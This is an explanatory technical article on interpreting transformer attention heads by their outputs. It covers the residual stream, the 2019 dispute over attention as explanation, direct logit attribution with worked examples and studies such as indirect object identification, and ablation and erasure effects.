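# Explaining attention heads by what they write: direct logit attribution and attention-output sparse autoencoders

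## What an attention head looks at and what it writes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It consists of a stack of layers, each typically containing a dozen or more attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. For example, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are" rather than "is", because "keys" is plural. But "keys" is three words before "cabinet", so some attention head has to carry that information forward. The smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers still use to test methods, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Larger models have hundreds or thousands.

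Interpretability researchers want to give each attention head a label, a short description of what it does. A pattern-based label, such as "attends to the subject of the sentence", is based on the head's attention pattern, which is the set of weights, summing to one, that the head uses to mix information from the positions it can reach. An output-based label, such as "raises the scores of plural verbs", is based on the head output, the vector that the head adds to the model's internal state.

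Researchers first labeled attention heads by their attention patterns, and those labels are still the familiar ones. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the roles that researchers have found for heads. The classic examples are heads that attend to the adjacent token, follow a syntactic dependency or focus on rare words. Only two of the sixteen studies in the survey's table of description methods deal with heads. The preference for patterns is understandable, because readers can understand a pattern printed over a sentence at once, whereas a head's output is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that they can't interpret by eye. Two methods based on the arithmetic inside a head are meant to make this output easier to interpret. Direct logit attribution converts it into effects on the model's predictions, and sparse autoencoders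 break it into more readable parts.

### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and the model then keeps one vector per position. Every layer adds its output to that vector, and later layers read the running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself and is just the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. Each output stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative.

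The unembedding matrix turns the model's final vector at each position into logits, one score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per vocabulary entry, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a real model, information from earlier words reaches the prediction only through attention heads, because the other main part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately.

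### What one head computes

An attention head moves information from source positions, $j$, to a destination position, $i$. In a model that predicts the next token, the sources are the destination itself and all earlier positions. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$ as the head reads it. The head has four weight matrices of its own and works in a space of $d_h$ dimensions, often 64 or 128, far fewer than the residual stream has.

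1. The head computes a query from the destination, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key from each source, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Their scaled dot product is the score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$.
2. A softmax over the sources turns the scores into the attention pattern: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$.
3. The head computes a value from each source, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and adds the values up with the weights of the pattern. The result is the z vector, $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.
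4. The output matrix takes the z vector back to the width of the residual stream: $h_i = W_O z_i$. This is the head output.
5. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream at position $i$.

Software usually does the last two steps in a different, faster way. It stacks the z vectors of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two procedures are equivalent, because cutting the large matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of separate head outputs. We can therefore ask what a single head wrote, even though the code never computes that vector on its own.

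The query and key matrices affect only the attention pattern, and the value and output matrices affect only what the head writes given that pattern. Elhage and colleagues call these halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and predict that the split will cause certain errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model attends back to "keep" and helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV circuit's only input is the source token "keep", so it has to raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" together. The words "in" and "at" affect only how strongly the head attends. The head must therefore also raise the logits for the nonsensical completions "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues report that they often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

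### A sum over source positions

Put steps three and four together and the head output becomes

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

With the attention pattern held fixed, a head's output is a linear sum with one term for each source position. Elhage and colleagues describe fixing the patterns as running the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and using the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones on the second. In an attention-only transformer, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

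We can take the dot product of $h_i$ with any direction, such as a row of the unembedding or a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder. The result splits into the same terms, so we can measure how much of it came from each source. Since $x_j$ is itself a sum of the embedding and earlier layers' outputs, each term splits again by the earlier component that supplied it. Every method for describing a head by its output uses one of these splits.

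The linearity holds only if we freeze both the attention pattern and the normalisation scale. Normalisation rescales the stream vector before the head reads it, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Bias terms, where a model has them, add a constant. Freezing the pattern is the more serious condition because the model computes the pattern from the same text, so changing "keys" to "key" may change the attention weights as well as the values. The sum exactly describes what the head writes in one run on one prompt, but it doesn't predict what the head would write on a different prompt.

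### How a pattern can mislead

An attention head's output is a sum of transformed vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight. A printed attention pattern contains only the weights, so a label based on it can be wrong in many ways.

A head can put a large attention weight on a position that contributes almost nothing to its output. Suppose a head at "cabinet" puts a weight of 0.80 on the first token and 0.15 on "keys", while the transformed vectors $W_O W_V x_j$ at those positions have lengths 0.1 and 4. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.08, and "keys" contributes one of length 0.60. The contribution from "keys" is more than seven times as long, even though the attention pattern shows the head attending mostly to the first token.

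Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this throughout BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills in masked words. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through its 144 heads and recorded, for each pair of positions, both the weight and the length of the weighted vector. Judged by weight alone, the heads seemed to attend mostly to punctuation and to two special markers that carry no text, one that opens the input and one that separates its parts. Measured by length, the contributions of all these tokens were generally small. Larger weights on the markers tended to go with shorter unweighted vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator and −0.34 for the opening marker, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This helps to explain why, in a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, changing the very large weights that heads placed on the separator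 hardly affected BERT's predictions. Attending to the separator may be how a head writes almost nothing, since softmax weights must sum to one and so cannot all be zero.

Models that predict the next token similarly give a lot of attention to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026) came across this by accident in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, while measuring how average attention changes with distance in several small open models. Attention fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. But at a distance of 100 tokens, where their sampling happened to land on the first position, the average weight in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model jumped to more than three and a half times its value at a distance of 5. They measured only weights, so their results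 do not establish that the first token contributes little. Establishing that requires measuring the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. Vector length is also an imperfect guide to contribution, because two long vectors can cancel in the sum, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect later in the model.

Even where the attended position matters, the pattern shows where the information comes from but not what it is. A head that attends from "cabinet" to "keys" might copy the word, making "keys" more likely as the next token, or it might pass on only the fact that the noun is plural. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of 12 heads mostly copied the tokens they attended to. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. They also noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token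 and whose OV circuits roughly reverse the sign of what they read, possibly to delete it, though the pattern can look the same as when a head copies the token.

Another mistake is to treat the token at the attended position as the information stored there. The two are roughly the same in the earliest layers, where the residual stream holds little besides the token's embedding. In later layers, each position also holds information that earlier heads have moved to it. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on this. If the text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to "Dursley" because an earlier head has written at that position which token came before it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an ordinary "a", partly because an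 earlier head had stored information about Zambia there.

The choice of prompts can also hide some of what a head does if the head is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated roles. A researcher who studies line breaks will collect text with line breaks, find a head that attends from each newline to the one before, and label it a line-break head. Luger and colleagues looked at such a head on a broad sample of text and found that it also links the two pieces of a split year and the pieces of long words. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) criticize hand-made prompts more generally for leaving out the irrelevant context of real text, and they collect their examples from existing Java programs instead.

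Finally, different attention patterns can give the same prediction. Keeping the z vector of a 64-dimensional head fixed imposes 64 equations on the attention weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. A text of 200 tokens has 200 weights, so they can shift in at least 135 independent directions without changing the z vector. Some shift is always possible because softmax weights are never exactly zero, but its size depends on the values. Keeping only the final prediction unchanged is an easier condition to meet. There is a well-known dispute over whether the existence of these alternative patterns disqualifies attention as an explanation.

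### Attention as explanation: the dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mostly with recurrent networks, the kind of language model that transformers have since displaced. Their network reads a text in both directions, produces one hidden vector per word, averages those vectors using a single set of attention weights, and uses the result to classify the text. They reasoned that if the weights explain the classification, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different classification.

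To measure agreement, they compared the attention weights with how sensitive the output is to each word (its gradient) and with how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that treats each word on its own, both figures rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the low agreement comes from the recurrent network's hidden vectors, which mix information from the whole text before attention reaches them. A heat map then assigns the weight to a single word, even though the vector at that position also holds much information from other words.

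In the other test, Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights of trained networks directly. First they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. Then they searched, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In the standard illustration, a negative film review, the network's own attention fell on "waste", and the search found weights that fell on "was" instead, with the same output of 0.01 (where 0 is negative and 1 is positive). Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. Hospital records were an exception. When the network had classified a patient as diabetic, altering the weights did change the result, which Jain and Wallace attributed to a few highly indicative words.

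Jain and Wallace (2019) conceded that gradients are no gold standard, that irrelevant words may add noise to a rank correlation, and that the network itself might never produce the alternative attention weights they had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) based their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on the last point. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so imposing other weights from outside doesn't show that any model would produce them. The search for alternative weights also had a lot of freedom, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the weights only had to reproduce the single number that a two-way classifier outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that other weightings can exist, but argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", so attention can provide an explanation without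 providing the only one.

They first checked the datasets by retraining with the attention weights forced to be equal for all words. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes records, it dropped from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they retrained the same network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies between runs. It was stable on short film-review sentences but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights there less impressive.

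They then trained whole networks to match the original's outputs while keeping their attention as far from the original's as possible. The networks did this with normal accuracy, though their attention weights were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. Finally, they used attention weights from several sources as fixed weights in a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the adversarial weights were equally good explanations, they should have helped the simple model as much as the original weights did. The simple model's F1 scores were as follows.

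| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial weights were much worse guides than the learned weights, except on the anemia records, so learned attention does pick out words that matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter still did not call attention a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches how the model reached its answer. They had confirmed that adversarial networks exist for several tasks, and they thought this should worry anyone who uses attention to find the one true explanation. They defended using attention for plausible explanations, which make sense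 to a reader but may not be faithful.

Faithfulness is what matters for labelling heads, and the two papers agree about it more than their titles suggest. Whether other attention patterns can produce the same output seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to extend the trained-adversary method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention distributions on those tasks. This does not prove that none exist, but it fits the counting argument that the more an output specifies, the fewer patterns can reproduce it. A next-token prediction specifies tens of thousands of logits, but a transformer also has many heads, and changing one may make little difference to the output.

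### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of models that generate text have not settled the question. Building on Jain and Wallace, Dangal and Shakya added a bonus, before the softmax, to the score of every function token (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head of every layer. At the largest bonus, mean attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the one-billion-parameter LLaMA, and there were preliminary signs that they got worse in the three-billion-parameter LLaMA. In a fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries, however, did improve predictions. They conclude that function tokens matter because of what the model has computed at their positions, and that the average attention these tokens receive is only a description of the model.

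The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. For OPT-1.3B, the increase from 0.0113 to 0.0131 is large in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase at a distance of 5 tokens but looked for effects at 40 to 90 tokens, and they tested each LLaMA model with only two random seeds. A uniform bonus across all heads is also weak evidence of what any single head's pattern is worth. The study does undermine the habit of averaging attention over heads and layers and treating the average as a cause.

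Katzy and colleagues make the best recent case for studying attention patterns. They trained a vision-style network on the patterns of StarCoder2, a family of models for program code whose largest member has 1,920 heads. From the patterns alone, with no access to the right answer, they could predict whether a code completion would be correct with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy, depending on the task. Removing selected heads during generation raised the code model's accuracy by up to 13.6 per cent, but removing too many made it collapse. Patterns therefore contain information about whether a computation is succeeding, and they are easy to collect in bulk. But this is not enough to label a head, because a pattern can indicate that a completion is likely to be wrong without showing what the head contributes to it. The removal experiments don't isolate the effect of the pattern either, since removing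 a head also deletes its output. Katzy and colleagues propose the method as a way to choose heads for closer study.

The dispute continues partly because nobody can observe faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. Such proxies include agreement with gradients, resistance to adversarial weights and usefulness to a simpler model. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for causal tests of the descriptions that language models write of one another's components.

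Some researchers study both what a head attends to and what it writes. Luger and colleagues designed HeadVis, a tool for browsing heads, so that a user can start from the attention patterns over a large sample of text and form a guess about what the head does. The user can then pick any pair of positions and see which stored information made the head attend and which information it wrote.

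## Measuring what a head adds to the logits

Direct logit attribution measures how much of a logit comes directly from one component of the model. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". If the model's logit for "Mary" is two points higher than its logit for "John", the method divides those two points among the attention heads and the other components. This works because the final residual stream vector is the sum of the components' outputs and the unembedding is linear.

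### The procedure

1. Choose a token, or a pair of tokens to compare, and find its direction in the unembedding. For one token $a$, the direction is its row, $u_a$. For a pair, it is the difference between the two rows, $d = u_a - u_b$.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record the vector $o_c$ that each component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the last position. The components are the embedding, every attention head and every MLP, and their outputs sum to the final vector $x$.
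3. Record the scale $\sigma$ by which the final normalisation divides $x$, and treat it as a constant.
4. Take the dot product of each output with the direction and divide by the scale. The contribution of $c$ is $o_c \cdot d / \sigma$.
5. Add up the contributions and compare the total with the logit difference that the model produced. If they don't match, the list of components is incomplete or the code handles the normalisation wrongly.

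Many recent models use RMS normalisation, in which $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x$. The model also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which we can fold into the unembedding before the first step. We have to freeze $\sigma$ because there is no exact way to split it among the components. Once it is fixed, the contributions add up exactly.

Some researchers leave out the scale, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does in its formula. This doesn't change the ranking of the components on a single prompt, because every contribution is off by the same factor. But the contributions are no longer in logits, and averaging them over several prompts gives more weight to prompts with large final vectors.

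### An invented example

In an invented example, a model has a residual stream of only four dimensions. Its final vector is (2, −2, 2, 2), which has a root mean square of 2, and the direction for "Mary" minus "John" is (1, −1, 0, 0).

| Component | Output | Dot product with direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, −1, 1, 0) | 4 | +2 |
| Head B | (−1, 1, 2, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| Everything else | (0, −2, −1, 1) | 2 | +1 |
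| Sum | (2, −2, 2, 2) | 4 | +2 |

The logit for "Mary" is two higher than the logit for the other name. Head A adds two to this difference, head B subtracts one, and the rest of the model adds one. Most of the length of head B's output lies in the last two dimensions, which don't affect this difference but might affect the logits of other tokens.

Freezing the scale ignores how removing a head changes the scale itself. With the scale frozen, the lead without head B would be 3. If we recompute the scale, the final vector without head B is (3, −3, 0, 1), whose root mean square is about 2.18, so the lead is 6 / 2.18, or about 2.75. In a real model, later components might also respond to the missing output, which is one reason to check attributions by other means.

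Head A's contribution splits further by source position. The part that comes from source $j$ is

$$A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V x_j) \cdot d \,/\, \sigma .$$

Suppose head A puts 80 per cent of its attention on the first token of the text and 20 per cent on "Mary". The first token's transformed vector has a dot product of 0 with the direction, so it contributes 0.8 × 0 = 0. The transformed vector at "Mary" has a dot product of 10, so it contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2, the head's entire contribution of +2. We would label head A as attending to the start of the text if we looked only at its attention pattern, but the attribution shows that it uses the position of "Mary" to raise "Mary" over "John".

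*Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives pseudocode for computing this split efficiently. The program multiplies the direction by the transpose of $W_O$ once per head, which gives a vector of $d_h$ dimensions, and takes the dot product of that vector with each value vector. This avoids building a full-width vector for every source. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies* sums the contributions over whole spans of the prompt to find how much of a logit comes from each of two blocks of input.

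### One logit or a difference

Differences between logits are easier to interpret than single logits. The softmax subtracts the same quantity from every logit to get the log probabilities, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this identity to justify working with differences. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" a logit of 15.35 on a prompt like the one above. The difference is 2.74, so "Mary" should be about $e^{2.74} \approx 15.5$ times as probable as "John". The probabilities are 70.07 and 4.54 per cent, which matches that ratio up to rounding.

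A single logit has no such meaning, since a component that raised every logit by five would seem to contribute a lot to "Mary" without changing any probability. In the tutorial's example, the other likely tokens include "the", "them" and "his", so part of the logit for "Mary" also reflects how much more likely the model makes a name than an article or a pronoun. Subtracting the logit for "John" removes most of that part and leaves the choice between the two names.

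However, the logit difference can hide a head that raises both names equally. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of this task with six names. The models had no MLPs or normalisation, so the decomposition is exact. A model with one layer and two heads solved the task perfectly. Adhikari projected each head's output onto the directions for the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference. The first head's output was closest to the sum and the second head's was closest to the difference, though the second also wrote somewhat along the sum. Both heads raise the correct name's logit, while their effects on the incorrect name's logit roughly cancel. Looking only at the difference would give the first head little credit, even though it supplies part of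 the correct name's logit.

### One prompt or an average

An attribution on one prompt is exact for that prompt but may reflect its particular words. The TransformerLens tutorial uses eight prompts in four pairs, where the two prompts in a pair differ only in who gives the object away and therefore in which name is correct. In one pair, the logit difference was 1.72 when the answer was "Dan" and 5.28 when it was "Sid". Much of that gap must come from the names themselves or their order in the sentence. Averaging within pairs removes most of this effect. The logit differences for individual prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77, but the pair averages range from 3.25 to 4.18, with an overall mean of 3.55. The names are all single tokens and the prompts all have the same number of tokens, so the same position can be compared across prompts.

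Averaging can also cancel out a head's effects. If a head raises a logit by three on half of the prompts and lowers it by three on the other half, its average contribution is zero. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) avoids this for a model that places digits in the cells of a grid. It sorts the examples by whether a digit already appears in a given column, then averages the head's contributions within each group. When the digit is present, one head lowers its logit in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in the other columns of the same block. An average over all columns would have mixed these two effects.

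### Biases and centering

The table of contributions should list biases separately. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. According to the tutorial, the bias in the final normalisation raises "John" by about one logit relative to "Mary" on every prompt. Without it, the sum of the contributions would differ from the true logit difference by that amount. The bias cancels when we average over pairs of prompts with the names swapped.

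A bias in a head's value vectors adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the attention pattern is, because the attention weights sum to one. A split of the output by source position should list this vector separately. Otherwise, each source token is credited with a share of the constant vector in proportion to its attention weight.

TransformerLens also adjusts GPT-2's weights before the analysis in ways that leave its probabilities unchanged. It folds the learned weights of each normalisation into the matrices that follow. It centers what each component writes, so that the entries of every output average zero and the normalisation has no mean left to subtract. This centering applies only to models with layer normalisation, because RMS normalisation does not subtract a mean. Finally, it centers the unembedding by subtracting the average row from every row. This does not change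 the difference between two tokens' logits. For a single token, the contribution then shows how far the component raises that token's logit above the vocabulary average, so a component that raises every logit equally has a contribution of zero.

### Where the method came from

Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens, which dates from 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if the model ended there. This gives a prediction for each layer, so a researcher can see how the answer develops. But each prediction reflects everything written to the stream up to that point, including the embedding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents direct logit attribution as the same projection applied to what a single layer or head adds.

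When both methods use one frozen scale, the lens gives a running total, and the attributions are exactly the amounts by which that total changes at each layer. In practice, the lens usually normalises each intermediate vector by its own scale, so the changes between its readings match the attributions only roughly.

Elhage and colleagues supplied the version for individual heads in 2021. Ignoring normalisation and biases, they expanded the equation for a one-layer attention-only model into a sum of paths from input to output. One path runs directly from the current token's embedding to the unembedding, and each head adds one more. A head in this model has no other route to the logits, so its term is its entire effect on them when the attention pattern is fixed. In a deeper model, later heads and MLPs also read what a head writes, and direct logit attribution doesn't count effects that pass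 through them.

### The indirect object identification task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to a complete behavior of GPT-2 small, called indirect object identification because the model has to name the person who receives something. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names as the giver, as in the sentence about Mary and John. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates and 100 first names, the model gave the receiver's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3 per cent of the time, and the mean difference was 3.56.

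*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark and reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model. The lower figure may come from a stricter test in which the right name has to score higher than every other token. Wang and colleagues found that the receiver's probability averaged 49 per cent, which often left substantial probability for words other than the two names.

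Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names, held all the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the logit difference. Path patching is closely related to direct logit attribution, but it compares the head's output with its output on another prompt, while direct logit attribution in effect compares it with zero. Path patching also includes effects that pass through later MLPs.

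Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had large effects. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name. These heads, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, gave on average 0.59 of their attention to the receiver's name. To see what the heads wrote, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding row of each name. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They did not scale these dot products for the final normalisation, but report that approximate corrections gave similar results.

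Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead increased the preference for the right name. These negative name mover heads differ from the name movers only in the sign of what they write. They also attend to the names, but they lower the logits of the ones they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction gets a high loss in training.

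Wang and colleagues plot the sizes of the direct effects without listing them, but they list how the logit difference changed when they removed heads from the 26-head circuit they had identified. They removed a head by replacing its output with an average over prompts with unrelated names.

| Head removed | Heads already removed | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
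| 9.9 | none | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 11.10 | 10.7 | 3.27 | 4.07 |

Four of the five changes have the sign that the direct effects would suggest. The exception is head 9.6, which was removed last. Its direct effect is positive, but removing it slightly raised the difference. Removing a head also changes the input to later heads, so it doesn't measure the direct effect alone.

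The name movers perform only the last step of the task. Earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer the name movers' attention away from it. These earlier heads work mainly by changing where other heads attend, so direct logit attribution assigns them low scores even if the model depends heavily on them.

### Recent studies of larger models

Direct logit attribution requires access to a model's weights and internal activations, so recent studies use open models. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, applied it to five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They collected solutions to determinant and calculus problems in which the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and otherwise calculated correctly. They ran the model on each solution up to that sign and measured how much each layer's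 MLP contributed to the logit of the written sign minus the logit of the other sign. In most of the models, a few layers near the end contributed most of the difference.

Sorting the cases by the sign the model wrote revealed two kinds of layer. Layer 79 of the Llama model supports the sign the model is about to write. When the model wrote a plus in a determinant problem, this layer added 2.99 logits to the plus if it was wrong and 3.38 if it was right. Layer 75 of the Qwen model favors the minus sign whichever sign the model writes. When that model wrote a plus, the layer contributed −0.72 logits to the plus if it was wrong and −1.02 if it was right.

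The study provides less evidence about attention heads, because Agarwal and colleagues attributed the signs to MLPs. They tested attention separately by ablation and found that no single head accounted for the effect. A clear attribution also did not guarantee control over the model. Removing the direction for the sign from the residual stream reversed 4 to 93 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and task.

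In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for the heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer requires understanding a passage and not just copying the word attended to. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", a person the passage connects with the tower. For each head and source position, they computed the contribution to the answer token's logit, leaving out the normalisation scale.

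Because Gema and colleagues used a single logit, they had to discount heads that raise the answer's logit whatever they attend to. They summed each head's contributions from the relevant passage, then subtracted what the head contributes on average over the same number of tokens elsewhere in the text. In their hypothetical example, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3. That is about 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores high. Simply summing over all positions would give 63, almost all of it from irrelevant text.

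Gema and colleagues tested the scores on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an earlier method, which scores a head higher for attending to the token that the model then outputs, reduced it only to 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the scores find heads that matter for retrieval, but weaker evidence about what those heads write, because they disabled each head by replacing its query with an average one. That disrupts where the head attends but doesn't change its value and output matrices.

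A more direct comparison used the same scoring method but replaced the contribution to the logit with the attention weight. In three of the six models, the heads chosen by contribution did more damage when disabled than those chosen by attention weight. The two scores did about equally well in two others. Attention-based scores did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling their top 20 heads reduced the overlap measure to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the contribution-based scores.

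In Gemma-3-27B and the Qwen3 models, most of the highest-scoring heads were in late layers. Gema and colleagues caution that direct contributions tend to be larger there because fewer later components can alter what the head has written. They also ranked heads by activation patching, which replaces a head's activation during a run and so also captures its indirect effects. This ranking also favored late layers, but its top ten shared only two heads with the top ten by direct contribution in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B.

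## Checking a logit attribution for erasure, indirect effects and self-repair

Removing a head may have a much smaller or larger effect than its direct logit attribution suggests. For example, Gema and colleagues' two rankings of heads had little in common. To explain such disagreements, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of replacing a component's output. The total effect is the change in a logit when every later component can respond to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when all the other components keep their original outputs.

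Suppose we replace a head's output $o_h$ with another vector, $\tilde{o}_h$. If we freeze the final normalisation scale, the direct effect on the logit difference is

$$\frac{(\tilde{o}_h - o_h)\cdot d}{\sigma}.$$

The direct effect of replacing a head's output with zeros is to change the logit difference by the head's attribution with the sign reversed. Removing a head with an attribution of +2 should therefore lower the logit difference by 2, as long as the outputs of later components and the normalization scale stay the same. In practice, both usually change.

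### Ways of replacing a head's output

Ablation means replacing an output to remove the information in it. The meaning of the result depends on which of several possible replacements we choose.

| Method | Replacement | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | How much the prediction depends on everything the head writes, including anything it writes on every prompt |
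| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many prompts | How much the prediction depends on the way this output differs from the average |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another prompt, picked at random | How much the prediction depends on information specific to this prompt |
| Activation patching | The head's output on a chosen prompt that differs in one respect, such as a name | Whether the head's output carries that difference |
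| Path patching | Any of the above, but only in the input to one later component or to the unembedding | Whether the effect travels by that route |

Resample ablation has the advantage that the head produces the replacement vector on some text. However, McGrath and colleagues found that the results varied substantially with the replacement prompt, and they used 15 replacements for each measurement.

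*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that zero, mean and resample ablation all remove an uncontrolled amount of information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. The activation that favors neither answer is the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement takes it well below 3, so the ablation adds a strong signal for "false" when it was meant only to remove the signal for "true". The same problem can arise for any direction in a head's output.

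### Erasure

Direct logit attribution counts everything a head writes to the residual stream, even if a later component cancels it by writing the negative. The total over all components is still correct, but the head gets a large positive attribution and the components that cancel it get large negative ones, even though their combined effect is close to zero.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model built for interpretability research. They measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later layers using the projection ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, where $a$ is the residual stream vector and $b$ is the component's output. The ratio is about 1 when the whole output is present and about 0 when none of it is.

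For head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2), the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2. Together they removed a median of about 91 per cent of its output over 300 samples of training text.

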